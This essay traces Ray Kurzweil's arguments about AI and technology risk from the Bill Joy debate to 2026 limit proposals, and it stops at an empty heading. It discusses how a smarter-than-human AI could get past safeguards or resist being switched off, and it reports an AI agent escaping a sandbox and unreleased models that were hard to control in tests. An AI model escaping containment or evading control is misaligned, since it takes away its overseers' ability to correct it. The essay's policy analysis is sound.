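# Ray Kurzweil on the dangers of AI, 2000 to 2026

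## The reply to Bill Joy, 2000 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has forecast the course of computing for several decades. He was the principal developer of the first optical character recognition system that could read any typeface, invented the first reading machine for the blind, and later became a researcher at Google. He predicts human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks, by 2029. He predicts that the Singularity, his name for the point when merged human and machine intelligence has grown about a millionfold, will come in 2045. The New Republic's *The Prophet* traces the forecast of a Singularity by mid-century to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, though commentators usually count him among the optimists. In 2000, an article by the computer scientist Bill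 Joy drew him into a public argument over those dangers.

Both dates rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress, above all in computing, is exponential. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), he derives it from feedback: the best methods of one stage are used to make the methods of the next, so each stage passes faster than the one before. He estimates that the pace doubles about every decade, and that the 21st century will therefore bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its first years. After ten doublings the pace is 1,024 times the starting one, and counting each decade at its closing pace gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Counting each decade at its opening pace halves the total. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, takes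 "progress" to mean gains in knowledge, understanding or well-being, and finds the claim wildly wrong on that reading. The exact total matters little for the argument about danger, because anyone who accepts the law has to expect the dangerous tools early, along with the useful ones.

### Joy's alarm

Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In the autumn of 1998, after a technology conference, he was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle. Kurzweil held that technology would improve ever faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought sentient robots were science fiction. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, his article in the April 2000 issue of Wired, Joy (2000) recalled being unsettled to hear an inventor he respected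 make a strong case that they were possible. Kurzweil gave him part of the forthcoming *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and after reading it Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and Kurzweil had reprinted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kaczynski imagined that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until society depended on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". In his scenario, people neither handed power to the machines nor lost it in a revolt. Kurzweil later told a panel, which Partisan Review printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology. He said he therefore decided to focus on them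 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy picked up the bad scenarios from there.

Joy's article concerns genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), with AI included under robotics. The products of all three can copy themselves, so one robot can become many, Joy wrote, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while GNR might let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Joy wrote that by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which would be enough to build an intelligent robot. It was then "only a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

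Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines, but Joy thought nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere itself. He saw relinquishment, giving up whole fields of research because they are too dangerous, as the only alternative. He cited biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States had abandoned them unilaterally and a 1972 treaty then outlawed them. Joy also reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which, taken literally, allows for a risk of nearly one in two, and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

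### What Kurzweil granted and what he refused

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered Joy in the magazine Interactive Week on October 23, 2000, and republished the essay on his own website the following April. He wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies and had "played a role in bringing these dangers to Bill's attention". In public debates he often defended Joy against people who called the scenarios impossible. He thought such sceptics placed the dangers too far off because they assumed that change would continue at its present pace. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and that nanotechnological self-replicators were at least one decade away and probably more than two. He and Joy disagreed about "granularity", meaning how large a piece of technology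 society can and should give up.

His main argument against giving up whole fields is that benefits and dangers come from the same tools. The biotechnology that could produce a designer pathogen had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asks whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that work on their treatments must end because somebody might misuse it. He too quotes Kaczynski, from a passage describing modern technology as a single system in which nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. Kurzweil accepts that description but disagrees with Kaczynski about whether the benefits outweigh the harms, since he thinks few people in 2000 would go back to the short and disease-ridden lives of two centuries earlier.

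The other arguments are about whether stopping is possible. In a competitive economy, relinquishing technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". A long trend toward miniaturisation leads to nanotechnology, and many projects pursue it for different ends, so a government could not stop it by closing a single project. A ban would also push research underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise.

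These arguments vary in strength. The economic argument explains why stopping is hard but does not show that continuing is safe, and Joy had already cited the same commercial pressure as a reason for alarm. The argument that a ban would drive work underground fits pathogens, for which a small laboratory may be enough. It fits nanotechnology less well because, according to the Kaczynski passage that Kurzweil endorses, advanced work depends on costly equipment and a rich society, and a hidden group would have neither. Kurzweil also does not answer Joy's precedent of biological weapons. But Joy conceded that GNR, unlike the nuclear technologies of 1945, does not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and that enforcing a ban would take inspection on an unprecedented scale. That concession is close to Kurzweil's point about shared tools, which his essay relies on most.

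### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil's alternative, which he calls fine-grained relinquishment, is to give up specific dangerous designs or acts and let the field go on. His first example is the set of safety guidelines for nanotechnology that the Foresight Institute, founded by Eric Drexler, drafted after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Their central rule is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." An engineer can satisfy the rule by making a device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, so that an escaped device runs out of supplies. Joy took part in revising the guidelines. At a session in May 2000, a month after his article, he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

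The second example is the broadcast architecture, designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A self-replicating system normally carries a full set of plans for itself, as living things do. In the design described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a central computer holds the plans and transmits instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out step by step without storing them. If the operator cuts the signal, the constructors cannot copy themselves or do anything else, which is why Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe". Kurzweil adds that this design is not possible in biology. Freitas and Merkle observe that a cell's nucleus instructs its protein-making machinery in much the same way, but the nucleus travels with the cell, so nobody outside can switch off the broadcast.

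Both safeguards work only for people who choose to adopt them. The philosopher Max More made this point in May 2000 in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, the Extropy Institute's reply to Joy, which already credits Kurzweil with the idea of fine-grained relinquishment. More favoured the idea but expected less cautious or less benevolent developers to refuse. Kurzweil's objection to broad bans therefore also applies to his narrow ones, though with less force, because a narrow ban leaves responsible researchers free to work on defences. More concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster than anyone else.

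Kurzweil himself proposed further protections: oversight by regulators, technical "immune" responses tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement. He knew the surveillance would be contentious. He mentioned the automated monitoring of telephone calls and the FBI's Carnivore system for reading e-mail, and called the balance between privacy and protection a profound challenge. By 2003 he was describing the need for defences much as More had. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he wrote in *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (Kurzweil Library, 2003).

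Kurzweil also took his case to Congress, testifying before the House Science Committee in April 2003, when he was on the board of the nanotechnology company Zyvex. An amendment to a nanotechnology bill drew on the Foresight guidelines. According to Freitas and Merkle, the House text called for a safety study covering self-replicating machines, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

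### The question about friendly robots

Joy's list of dangers ended with machines more intelligent than people. Kurzweil includes them when he summarises Joy, and asks who can promise that such robots will "remain reliably friendly to mere humans". He never returns to the question. He goes on to discuss the dangers of pathogens and nanobots, and explains in any detail only safeguards against things that multiply.

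Those safeguards do not carry over easily to a machine that outthinks its controllers. The broadcast architecture is safe because the constructors are simple and the intelligence is in a computer under human control. With a smarter machine, the greater intelligence is in the thing being controlled. Regulation might still apply, but Kurzweil does not say what a regulator should require of such a machine. Kurzweil's remedies are even less suited to Kaczynski's scenario of growing dependence, in which people repeatedly choose machines because they make better decisions, without any runaway copying or malice.

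Kurzweil could have discussed runaway AI in the essay. Five months earlier, More had judged genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and had asked for more thought about limiting the latter. He had also pointed to a reply in Kurzweil's book, the forecast that people would merge with AI, but Kurzweil does not use it.

### Computer viruses as a test case

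Kurzweil cites computer viruses as evidence that society can cope with a self-replicating danger. When they first appeared, people feared that they would grow more sophisticated and destroy computer networks. Programmers responded with defences, which he likens to an immune system, and he estimates the remaining damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers and communication links. He anticipates the objection that computer viruses do not kill, and says it strengthens his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to release them and the response stays "relatively relaxed". He expects the response to be far more intense against something lethal on a large scale.

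He gives no source or calculation for the figure. Even if it is right, it compares total damage with total benefit, and a low ratio over some years is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe. The larger problem is that this immune system responds to a new virus only after someone's machine has caught it. An analyst then studies a sample, and a vendor sends protection to the machines the virus has not yet reached. This works only if the early victims are few and nearly everyone else survives long enough to receive the fix. Joy had already dismissed runaway copying on computer networks as at worst a "nuisance" that takes down a machine or a network. He warned that with GNR, people who put off the right course until every other has failed may find that it is no longer open to them. A more intense response would not help if it came after that point.

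Kurzweil is partly right that a defence can be prepared before an attack, because doctors gain practice from natural epidemics and laboratories can develop vaccines and detection methods in advance. He would call for this preparation in 2005. But this argument relies on evidence from medicine, and the record of computer viruses adds little to it. He also does not say what small early attacks could teach people how to defend against a machine more intelligent than its makers.

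The test case has also become harder since 2000. In November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, 2026). Attackers were using cheap AI models and software originally made for testing defences to probe everything a target had connected to the internet. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. The officials nevertheless saw no new kinds of weakness, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had observed.

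That partly supports Kurzweil's argument, because the defenders' knowledge had kept up, but many organisations had not applied it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses "tolerated for far too long". This is the relaxed response that Kurzweil described, and organisations could continue with it as long as most attacks were survivable. Defence also may not keep pace. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. None of this evidence covers the case that worried Joy, in which the first failure would leave no chance to recover.

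### Defending Joy's fears against Dertouzos

Kurzweil disputed Joy's remedy, relinquishment, but defended his diagnosis of the dangers. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, had attacked relinquishment from the opposite side in *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), published in MIT Technology Review. He argued that people are so bad at foreseeing what a technology will do that they shouldn't decide in advance which ones to forgo. He also doubted that intelligent machines were coming, arguing that faster chips would not be smarter, just as people don't become smarter by moving their arms faster. He thought society should wait to see whether the dangers were more than imaginary.

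Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, calls this shortsighted. He agrees that relinquishment is wrong but rejects the reason given. Machines were already getting smarter, he writes, citing a system that let him talk with a German speaker, each hearing the other's words in translation. He adds that technology can be dangerous well below human intelligence, as computer viruses show by copying themselves and doing damage. People also don't need to foresee every use of a technology, he argues, to see the danger in giving every college laboratory the power to make self-replicating pathogens.

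Dertouzos replied that exponential growth does not extend to the people who use the machines, whose needs and character hardly change. He argued that the ratio of good to evil uses follows the ratio of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant. This does not answer Kurzweil's point, because total harm still grows if the share of malicious people is constant while the harm each can do increases. The Argentine attack is a small example, since the attacker left the choice of method to the software. Dertouzos had a stronger argument when he said that nobody in 2001 had a basis for asserting that machine intelligence would, or would not, be achieved, since Kurzweil's extrapolation was a forecast that he wrote about as though it were closer to a finding.

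### The 1918 flu genome

In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which killed about 50 million people, and the US Department of Health and Human Services published its full genome in the public database GenBank. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), dated October 9, Kurzweil asked the government to take the sequence down. He wanted to limit access to scientists who had passed a security investigation, with criminal penalties for disclosure, and he wanted Congress to bar such data from the government's public websites.

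On October 17 he and Joy made the case together in the New York Times. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the 1918 flu genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". They thought publishing it was more dangerous than publishing plans for an atomic bomb. A bomb-maker needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone with the sequence could add the eight 1918 genes to an ordinary flu virus. They wrote that an atomic bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, while a released virus might kill tens of millions. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against natural and man-made viruses.

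The article applies fine-grained relinquishment to a real case. Kurzweil and Joy asked virologists not to publish the complete sequence of the 1918 strain, but did not ask them to stop studying it. They suggested that researchers could still report particular findings, such as a mutation that helps explain why the virus was so deadly. The article does not repeat Joy's call to abandon whole fields. Kurzweil went well beyond a design rule for nanomachines by accepting a limit on the spread of knowledge, which his own earlier statement had backed with criminal law.

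The problem of shared tools arose again here, on a smaller scale. Supporters of publication said that insights from the virus would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics, and the kind of defence Kurzweil wanted depends on many people having such knowledge. He proposed vetted access to separate the benefit from the danger, but it came too late for this genome. On October 9 Kurzweil had compared withdrawing the sequence to gathering horses back into the barn, and insisted that people should try. Eight days later he and Joy repeated the comparison but no longer insisted on trying. They hoped that the world would be "lucky this time" and have its defences ready before it needed them.

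## "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence" and the years around it, 2005 to 2017

### Unfriendly AI in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil's reply to Joy left open what would keep machines friendly once they were more intelligent than people. He gave an answer five years later in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He concedes that the broadcast architecture would be useless against "strong AI", his term for machines of at least human intelligence, because it works only on devices too simple to get round it. More generally, he writes that there is "no purely technical strategy that is workable" against a hostile strong AI, since a greater intelligence will always find a way past measures devised by a lesser one. He also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that designers would have to "get it right the first time" because nobody could recall a self-improving AI.

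Kurzweil relied on human values instead. He argued that AI would grow out of existing society, so people could best influence it by fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity now. He thought a free market would help, because developers would advance in small steps and customers would have to accept each one, whereas secretive government programmes, alongside underground development, would leave dangerous applications dominant. AI would also end up inside human bodies and brains, and would reflect human values "because it will be us". He admitted that the plan was vague ("If this sounds vague, it is") and "certainly not foolproof". He expected intelligence to leave biology behind eventually, and could only hope that human values would still have some influence by then. A few lines later he mentions "an apparent lack of consensus" about what those values should be,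 which is a problem for a strategy that consists of passing them on.

In a Terasem journal the next year, Kurzweil (2006) explained why he thought AI was the "most daunting challenge" of the three GNR technologies. He argued that a defence has to be more intelligent than the thing it defends against. Nanobots could therefore protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent technology could protect them from rogue nanobots, but he could name nothing that would protect people from a rogue intelligence greater than their own.

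The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, thought the book dealt far better with genes and nanobots than with AI. He answered the claim that AI will be "us" with "But which of us?", because he expected the wealthy and powerful to have it first. He doubted that Kurzweil would have left nuclear weapons to an open market, and pointed out that Kurzweil and Joy had just opposed the publication of the 1918 flu genome. He also denied that a greater intelligence must escape its safeguards, because designers could aim for a machine that does not want to circumvent them.

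Kurzweil's claim about circumvention is plausible for a barrier around a machine that wants to get out. It does not apply to a machine that doesn't want to, and Kurzweil was counting on such machines when he hoped that they would share human values. The alignment problem is how to get those values into the machine, and for a machine outside anybody's brain it is at least partly technical. Hibbard's proposal does not solve it either, because designers would have to know that they had succeeded before the machine became powerful enough for a mistake to be fatal.

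### The article in TIME

By late 2014, people more famous than Joy were warning about AI. Stephen Hawking said that AI "would take off on its own and redesign itself" and could end the human race, and Elon Musk said that "we are summoning the demon". Kurzweil answered them in *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, which TIME published on December 19. The philosopher Bert Olivier quotes both warnings in a reply to Kurzweil on the South African site Thought Leader.

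"Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence" is less reassuring than its title. Kurzweil accepts that AI may become an existential threat, and he ends with a "moral imperative to realize this promise while controlling the peril". Olivier took his insistence on safeguards as a sign that he was less optimistic about AI than he wanted readers to believe. But the text is still more reassuring than the 2005 book, because it leaves out his view that no technical safeguard would hold against a hostile AI smarter than people.

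He begins with the dangers that humanity has already survived. He met existential risk as a child, sitting under his desk during the civil-defence drills of the 1950s, and since then people have also faced the possibility that a bioterrorist could make an unstoppable virus. If AI becomes an existential threat, he writes, "it won't be the first one". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the situation is unprecedented, but it isn't very reassuring. Only survivors can look back on a risk of extinction, so their survival does not show that the odds were good. AI would also add to the older risks, which remain.

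### A billion or two billion hands

Kurzweil's best-known argument in the article is that AI is already widely distributed. He writes that it is in "1 billion or 2 billion hands", whereas in the typical film one or two groups fight for control of "the AI", or the AI fights humanity for control of the world. He adds that a child in Africa with a smartphone has better access to knowledge than the American president had 20 years earlier. The figure of one or two billion seems to be a count of smartphones. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, a 2017 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he made a similar point about access, but gave the number of smartphones as three billion and remarked that he had been saying two billion.

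This argument answers the first film plot but not the second. If the worry is that a few people will monopolise a powerful tool, it helps that many others have it too. Hawking worried about a system that acts on its own aims, and having a billion users would not make such a system safer. Wide use might even make it harder to switch off, as in Kaczynski's scenario of growing dependence.

The argument is also weaker against monopoly than it looks, because people can use a system without controlling it. Someone who uses an AI service on a phone does not decide how the company trains the model, which requests the model refuses, or which models the company withholds. More than a billion people used AI by late 2026, so Kurzweil was right that it would spread. But that November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic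 and OpenAI had far stronger models internally, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Her evidence came from more than two dozen sources rather than published results. If the sources are right, very few companies had the most capable AI, and they did not have firm control of it.

By 2017, Kurzweil had a stronger form of distribution in mind, when he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that open-source data and algorithms were generally a good idea. People who can inspect, copy and change a system have much more control over it than people who only use it, and they can misuse it more freely. In 2005, when he and Joy protested against the release of the flu genome, Kurzweil had treated wide distribution itself as the danger. He does not explain in TIME why AI should be different. One possible reason is that a virus is mostly useful for harm outside a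 laboratory, while ordinary people have many good uses for AI.

### Falling violence

Kurzweil expects groups of people enhanced by AI to keep fighting one another, but he takes comfort from the decline in violence described in Steven Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). In his summary of Pinker, the rate of death in war has fallen by a factor of hundreds in six centuries, and murder by a factor of tens. He says people think violence is rising because they now hear much more about what is wrong with the world.

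The figures are relevant to misuse, because if people have become less inclined to kill each other, fewer of them will want to use AI for killing. But they measure only what people do to each other, so they are not evidence about an AI with aims of its own. Even for misuse, the average can fall while the chance of one enormous loss grows, a problem that also weakened his earlier estimate of the damage from computer viruses. Nuclear weapons may have made great-power war rarer while making the worst possible war far deadlier. Kurzweil came close to making this point in 2017, when he recalled that 50 million people had died in the Second World War and that technology had made it worse. He said he was optimistic that humanity would make it through, but less optimistic that it would avoid "difficult episodes".

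### The 1975 Asilomar guidelines

Kurzweil cites biotechnology, which he puts a couple of decades ahead of AI, as evidence that safety strategies can work. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to assess the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on guidelines, which the industry has since revised. Kurzweil writes in TIME that these have "worked very well", with no significant problems, accidental or intentional, in 39 years.

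The comparison is good evidence against the choice Joy offered. Researchers recognised a danger before it harmed anyone, agreed on limits, and developed useful treatments without giving up the field. The rules also improved. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that the first guidelines had been somewhat vague and had later gained "more teeth", partly by becoming law. AI guidelines that seem vague may likewise be at an early stage.

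But Kurzweil's TIME article doesn't mention that the Asilomar guidelines followed a halt in research. As he tells it in *The Singularity Is Near*, the biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg suggested a moratorium because a gene for a poison might spread easily if it were put into something like a common cold virus. Researchers stopped for ten months. The guidelines required physical and biological containment and banned some types of experiment. Kurzweil concluded in the book that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" might be needed from time to time. In 2017, he cited Asilomar as a model while rejecting calls to ban AI or slow it down. The history he relied on supports a short, specific halt better than uninterrupted progress.

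Biotechnology's safety record is also less clean than Kurzweil suggested. In 2017 he said that accidents and abuse in the field had harmed no one, yet in 2005 he had complained that regulators paid too much attention to a handful of deaths in gene-therapy trials. He could reply that the scientists at Asilomar feared a different kind of accident from harm to a patient in an experimental treatment. Even a clean record would not show how much the Asilomar guidelines contributed, since the original danger may have been smaller than it seemed.

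The comparison fails most clearly on containment. A modified bacterium may mutate, but it cannot plan an escape from the laboratory. Kurzweil had argued that safeguards for simple replicators would not hold a strong AI because it could plan one. The Asilomar precedent is therefore most useful for AI systems that people can still contain, and for the people who build and use them, and least useful for the danger that Hawking and Musk had raised.

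### Time, standards and institutions

Kurzweil next argues that there is time to prepare. Most AI practitioners in 2014 thought human-level AI was several decades off, and although he expected it in 2029, he wrote that "either way, we do have time to devise ethical standards". His own date left about fifteen years. By his law of accelerating returns, much of the progress would come near the end of that period, so people would write most of the standards while AI systems were still much weaker.

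Others also took comfort in slow progress. Scientific American quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice a takeover and turn the computers off. The Fiscal Times' *2029*, a piece about Kurzweil's forecast, ends with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's opposing view that "we will only get one chance." Kurzweil had quoted much the same warning from Yudkowsky, with apparent approval. If this warning is correct, having years to write standards is enough only if somebody can also test them before they are needed.

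The standards Kurzweil mentions have little substance. He traces the subject back to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story, and reports a current proposal to define each AI program's mission clearly and build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. Encryption might keep out a thief, but it would not restrain a program that pursued its authorised mission in a harmful way. Kurzweil had also been sceptical of such safeguards in 2005, noting how easily people had stripped the copy protection from music files.

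Kurzweil calls the improvement of "human governance and social institutions" the most important safeguard. This repeats the 2005 strategy but omits the warning that it is vague and not foolproof. Olivier objected that if AI escapes human control, human governance becomes meaningless. That is true after an escape, but institutions also affect whether one happens, because they influence how hard companies race, what they must test and who can stop them. Kurzweil's argument would have been stronger if he had said which institutions should do this. He writes of advancing "our social ideals" and of the decline in violence, but proposes no law or regulator for AI.

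### The Asilomar AI Principles and the interviews of 2017

In January 2017 AI researchers and business leaders met at Asilomar for a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute took the biotechnology meeting as a precedent. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted a list of principles, revised it after surveying the participants, and kept only those that at least 90 percent of participants supported. The remaining 23, the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), cover research, ethics and longer-term issues. Under these principles, designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems share human values throughout their operation, teams should not cut corners on safety to win a race, and self-improving systems need "strict safety and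 control measures".

Kurzweil signed the Asilomar AI Principles. GeekWire named him among more than 800 early supporters, along with Musk and Hawking, whom he had answered in TIME. Speaking later as a participant, he described "a set of ethics which we all signed off on" and added that many of the principles were somewhat vague. They were looser than the 1975 Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA, since none of the 23 halts a line of research or bans an experiment. But they go further than his TIME article by calling for assured alignment and treating self-improvement as a separate hazard. It was less clear how anyone could meet those demands, and Kurzweil himself had written that no purely technical strategy would work.

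Kurzweil was blunter about the dangers in interviews that autumn than the TIME headline had been. Asked about Musk's warnings in Fortune's *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017), he said that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "are potentially existential risks", though he thought history showed technology helping people more than it hurt them. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he had first been delighted by what technology could cure, then alarmed by what it could destroy, and had finally become convinced that people have a moral duty to keep developing it while attending to the danger.

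The last question there came from Jaime Yassif of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, who asked what technologists should do about existential risk. Kurzweil said that there were technical strategies for keeping biotechnology and nanotechnology safe, but that no subroutine would keep an AI benign, because "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable". He said it was best never to face a hostile and more powerful AI, and next best to have a still more intelligent AI on one's own side. His strategy, again "not foolproof", was for people to practise the values they wanted future society to have.

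Earlier in the same interview, he had given a reason to doubt that good values pass so easily from a society to its machines. He said that AI often learns from examples of human behaviour and picks up people's racial and gender biases. He also said that researchers were working to remove those biases, and that a machine could end up less biased than the people it had learned from. Removing biases is a technical way to improve a machine's values, at least in a small and measurable case, and it is more promising than waiting for society to improve. But this does not show that the method would work on an AI smarter than its makers.

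## The pause letter refused and the extinction statement signed, 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. This was a much narrower halt than the one Joy had proposed in 2000. The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", with a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

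Kurzweil refused to sign the pause letter. He gave his reasons in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023), two short paragraphs dated April. Singularity Hub published them on May 5, and Singularity Group (2023), a company he co-founded, issued them as a press release on May 9. He objected that the letter's criterion was too vague, that those who paused would fall behind those who did not, and that the pause would set back research in medicine, education and renewable energy.

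### Where to draw the line

Kurzweil was right that the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague. Power could mean the computing used in training or scores on tests, and a model might pass GPT-4 on one measure and trail it on another. Outsiders would have had to check compliance without knowing how much computing went into GPT-4, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Better drafting could have fixed much of the vagueness, for instance by setting a limit on training computation. The proposed pause was temporary and applied to one kind of training run, so it met the standard Kurzweil had set for moratoriums in 2005 except that it lacked a clear definition.

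In late 2026 developers were still looking for a unit in which to set limits. That November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that companies would promise not to cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He wanted to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model goes through a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability *p* to the actual next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, which is about the same level if he was using natural logarithms, as is usual.

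Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. For example, if a passage has a total loss of 70, a model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.70, and an equally good model that splits it into 125 tokens scores 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion if every company tested its models on the same text.

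Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could be loosened as safety methods improved. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one did not.

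Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but he thought a limit based on loss had serious drawbacks. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expected the limit to push companies to do so. He also argued that the measure was easy to game.

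That September, Anthropic had suggested other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also planned to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. These measures reveal more about how a laboratory works than about whether one model is more powerful than another, so they would not have fixed the wording of the pause letter.

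Kurzweil's objection has held up well. More than three years later, two leading companies were still disputing how to measure what they wanted to limit. But Pachocki and Kaplan treated the difficulty as a technical problem to solve so that a limit could be set, and Kurzweil had offered no better criterion.

### Falling behind

Kurzweil's second objection was that those who agreed to pause "may fall far behind corporations or nations that disagree". He had made much the same economic argument against Joy. The signers of the pause letter had anticipated part of it by asking for a pause that included every key actor, with governments stepping in if necessary. A government can compel rival companies in its own territory to pause, but it cannot compel another country, and the signers did not explain how rival governments would reach an agreement or check on each other. Koetsier, in *Ray Kurzweil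 says no to AI research pause*, also found it hard to see how anyone could agree on and enforce a global moratorium.

The objection also assumes that a developer's main danger is falling behind. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* summarised a contrary argument by the researcher Katja Grace, who compared AI developers to people standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints for the treasure may fall through, so even a selfish person should tread carefully.

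Whether Grace's argument answers Kurzweil depends on whom a reckless company would endanger. If the danger is mainly to itself, each company has good reason to slow down whatever the others do. If one company can endanger everyone, a company that stops alone gives up the rewards and is still exposed to the recklessness of the rest. Extinction is a danger of the second kind, so Grace's argument supports a common agreement, which the signers had asked for, better than it supports stopping alone.

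Two companies have since voluntarily paused or delayed work on their models for shorter periods. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. The company said this came "at a real competitive cost". On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

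These cases suggest that a leading company can tolerate holding back for a few weeks, much less than six months. They also support Kurzweil's point about competition, since Altman and Brockman argued that the industry needs shared rules to keep cautious laboratories from being left behind. They saw the coordination problem as a reason to seek common limits, whereas Kurzweil had cited it as a reason not to sign a call for a common pause.

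### The cost to research

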